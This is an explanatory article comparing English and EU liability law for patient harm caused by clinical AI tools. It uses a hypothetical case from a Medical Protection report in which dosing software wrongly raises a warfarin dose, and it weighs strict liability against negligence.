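An NHS trust has a non-delegable duty of care, so it remains answerable for a patient's care even if someone else provides it. Clyde & Co conclude that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective. However, this duty generally requires people to take reasonable care and does not guarantee a good result. If the clinician, the trust and the developer were all careful, the patient may get no compensation, which Freshfields describe as the loss lying where it falls.

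A clinician's involvement can therefore do more to limit a developer's liability in England than in the EU. According to Out-Law News, the taskforce considers developers more likely to be liable the more autonomous their systems are. A dosing model has little autonomy in this sense if a clinician makes every decision, even if clinicians accept nearly every dose it recommends.

### A wrongly increased dose of warfarin

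*Closing the AI liability gap* (June 2026) includes an invented case as an example. The report is by Medical Protection, also known as the Medical Protection Society, a British organization that supports doctors who face claims.

A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. She tells her family doctor's practice that she has recovered from a short bout of diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose based on her recent blood tests, and the doctor follows the recommendation. A week later she is in hospital with bleeding in the gut and needs surgery and intensive care. Her INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, is well above the recommended range.

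Medical Protection does not give a reason for the wrong recommendation. Suppose the software cannot record a recent illness, even though a stomach upset can strengthen warfarin's effect. Suppose also that the software is a separate program, launched after the new directive took effect.

| | In an EU country | In England |
|---|---|---|
| To win against the developer, the patient must prove | A defect, her injury and the causal link, with help from presumptions | That the developer owed her a duty, was careless and caused the bleeding, unless a court treats the software as a product |
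| To win against the doctor, she must prove | Whatever national law requires, usually fault and causation | That no responsible body of doctors would have raised the dose, and that the increase caused the bleeding |
| If the developer withholds records | The court must presume that the software was defective | The court can impose penalties, but need not presume a defect |

In the EU, the missing question about illness would be strong evidence of a defect. Bleeding is a typical result of too much warfarin, so once the patient has proved the defect, the court would presume that it caused her injury. The developer could try to show that the illness alone would have caused the bleeding, but it could not reduce her compensation by blaming the doctor.

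In England, much depends on what the doctor knew. If the doctor had just heard about the vomiting and raised the dose without considering it, the software's recommendation would probably not be a good enough defence. If the message never reached the doctor, raising the dose might have been reasonable. The patient could then claim that the practice handled her message carelessly, or bring a claim against the developer. The claim against the developer would be easier to win if its own tests had shown that the program did badly after illness.

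Predictions differ on how English courts would treat the doctor. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, think clinicians are likely to be solely negligent for harm from software defects. Clyde & Co point out that a doctor who reasonably relied on the tool was not negligent, so the claim would fail. The second view seems closer to the *Bolam* test, but the first may better predict whom patients will sue, since the doctor is easier to find and the claim is more familiar.

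Causation should be easier to prove here than in septic shock. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 similar patients would have a serious bleed that week on the old dose and 10 in 1,000 on the new one. The chance that the dose increase caused her bleeding is then 8 in 10, above the usual threshold of one half. For harder cases, Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's suggestion that a court might approach causation differently if a black box makes it scientifically impossible to show what should have happened.

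The patient needs records from both the practice and the developer. The practice should have the blood results it entered and the dose the program recommended, and the developer has the software's test results, design documents and version history. The directive's disclosure rules cover only the parties to the case, so an EU patient who sues the developer alone would have to rely on national rules to get the practice's records. English courts can order the parties to disclose documents, and in some circumstances can order disclosure by outsiders or before a claim begins. In both the EU and England, she can request her own data under data protection law, but that would not give her the developer's test results.

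The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, while the directive gives patients three years to sue after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is liable. A developer could therefore delete the log of the warfarin recommendation before the patient has found a lawyer, unless other rules require it to keep the log for longer. Clyde & Co advises defendants in England to preserve audit trails, validation results, warnings and training records, which they may need for their defence.

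A doctor who is liable for a patient's injury may be able to recover part of the compensation from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But the developer must itself be liable to the patient, so the doubt about whether software counts as a product affects this claim too. A state scheme covers patients' claims against family doctors for NHS work in England, so taxpayers pay whatever the developer does not.

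Medical Protection expects the new directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 under the post-Brexit arrangements. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim against the developer that a patient in Liverpool, injured by the same program, does not have.

### Strict liability or negligence

Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, as the EU has done, with changes to suit the United Kingdom. It argues that developers control the design and behaviour of their systems, so they should bear the cost of defects, which would give them more reason to keep testing. Doctors might also be more willing to use the tools. Unlike the AMA, it does not propose a general liability shield for doctors. In the warfarin case, it thinks the developer should be liable as well as the doctor.

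Medical Protection has an interest in moving claims away from its members, but its argument is good for faults that only a developer can find. A patient should not have to prove which engineer was careless with a data set she has never seen. The promised saving for the NHS is less certain, because developers would insure themselves and raise their prices. Even then, a developer with a poor record would probably pay more for insurance than a careful one, which is better than charging the NHS for all of that developer's mistakes.

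The argument for negligence is that it is flexible. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, points out that a court can examine everyone who contributed to the harm, including a hospital that deployed a tool badly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness. Doctors may fairly say they cannot assess the software, but she thinks someone in the hospital's purchasing team owes it to patients and doctors to assess it and monitor it afterwards. Patients also need someone else to sue if the developer is abroad or insolvent.

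Phillips concedes that negligence law is unpredictable for medical AI, since courts have decided hardly any cases and nobody yet knows what standard they will apply. Guidance from professional bodies could make the law more predictable, because courts take it into account.

Her arguments are good reasons to keep negligence but not to reject strict liability, and the EU has both. Strict liability would be hardest on developers that took every reasonable precaution and still sold a defective model. Some of them might leave the market, although the defence for undiscoverable defects would protect a few. Without strict liability, the injured patient would bear the loss in these cases, despite having even less control over the model than the developer.

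British law will not change soon. Medical Protection reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing product liability and planned to consult on proposals in the second half of 2026. The medicines and devices regulator is also reviewing how to divide responsibility for AI between manufacturers, healthcare organizations and clinicians. In Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*, a health department spokesperson said that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, is drafting guidance on AI liability. The guidance could set out what records trusts and doctors should keep and how NHS Resolution will handle claims against them, but only Parliament or the courts can bring stand-alone software under the 1987 Act.
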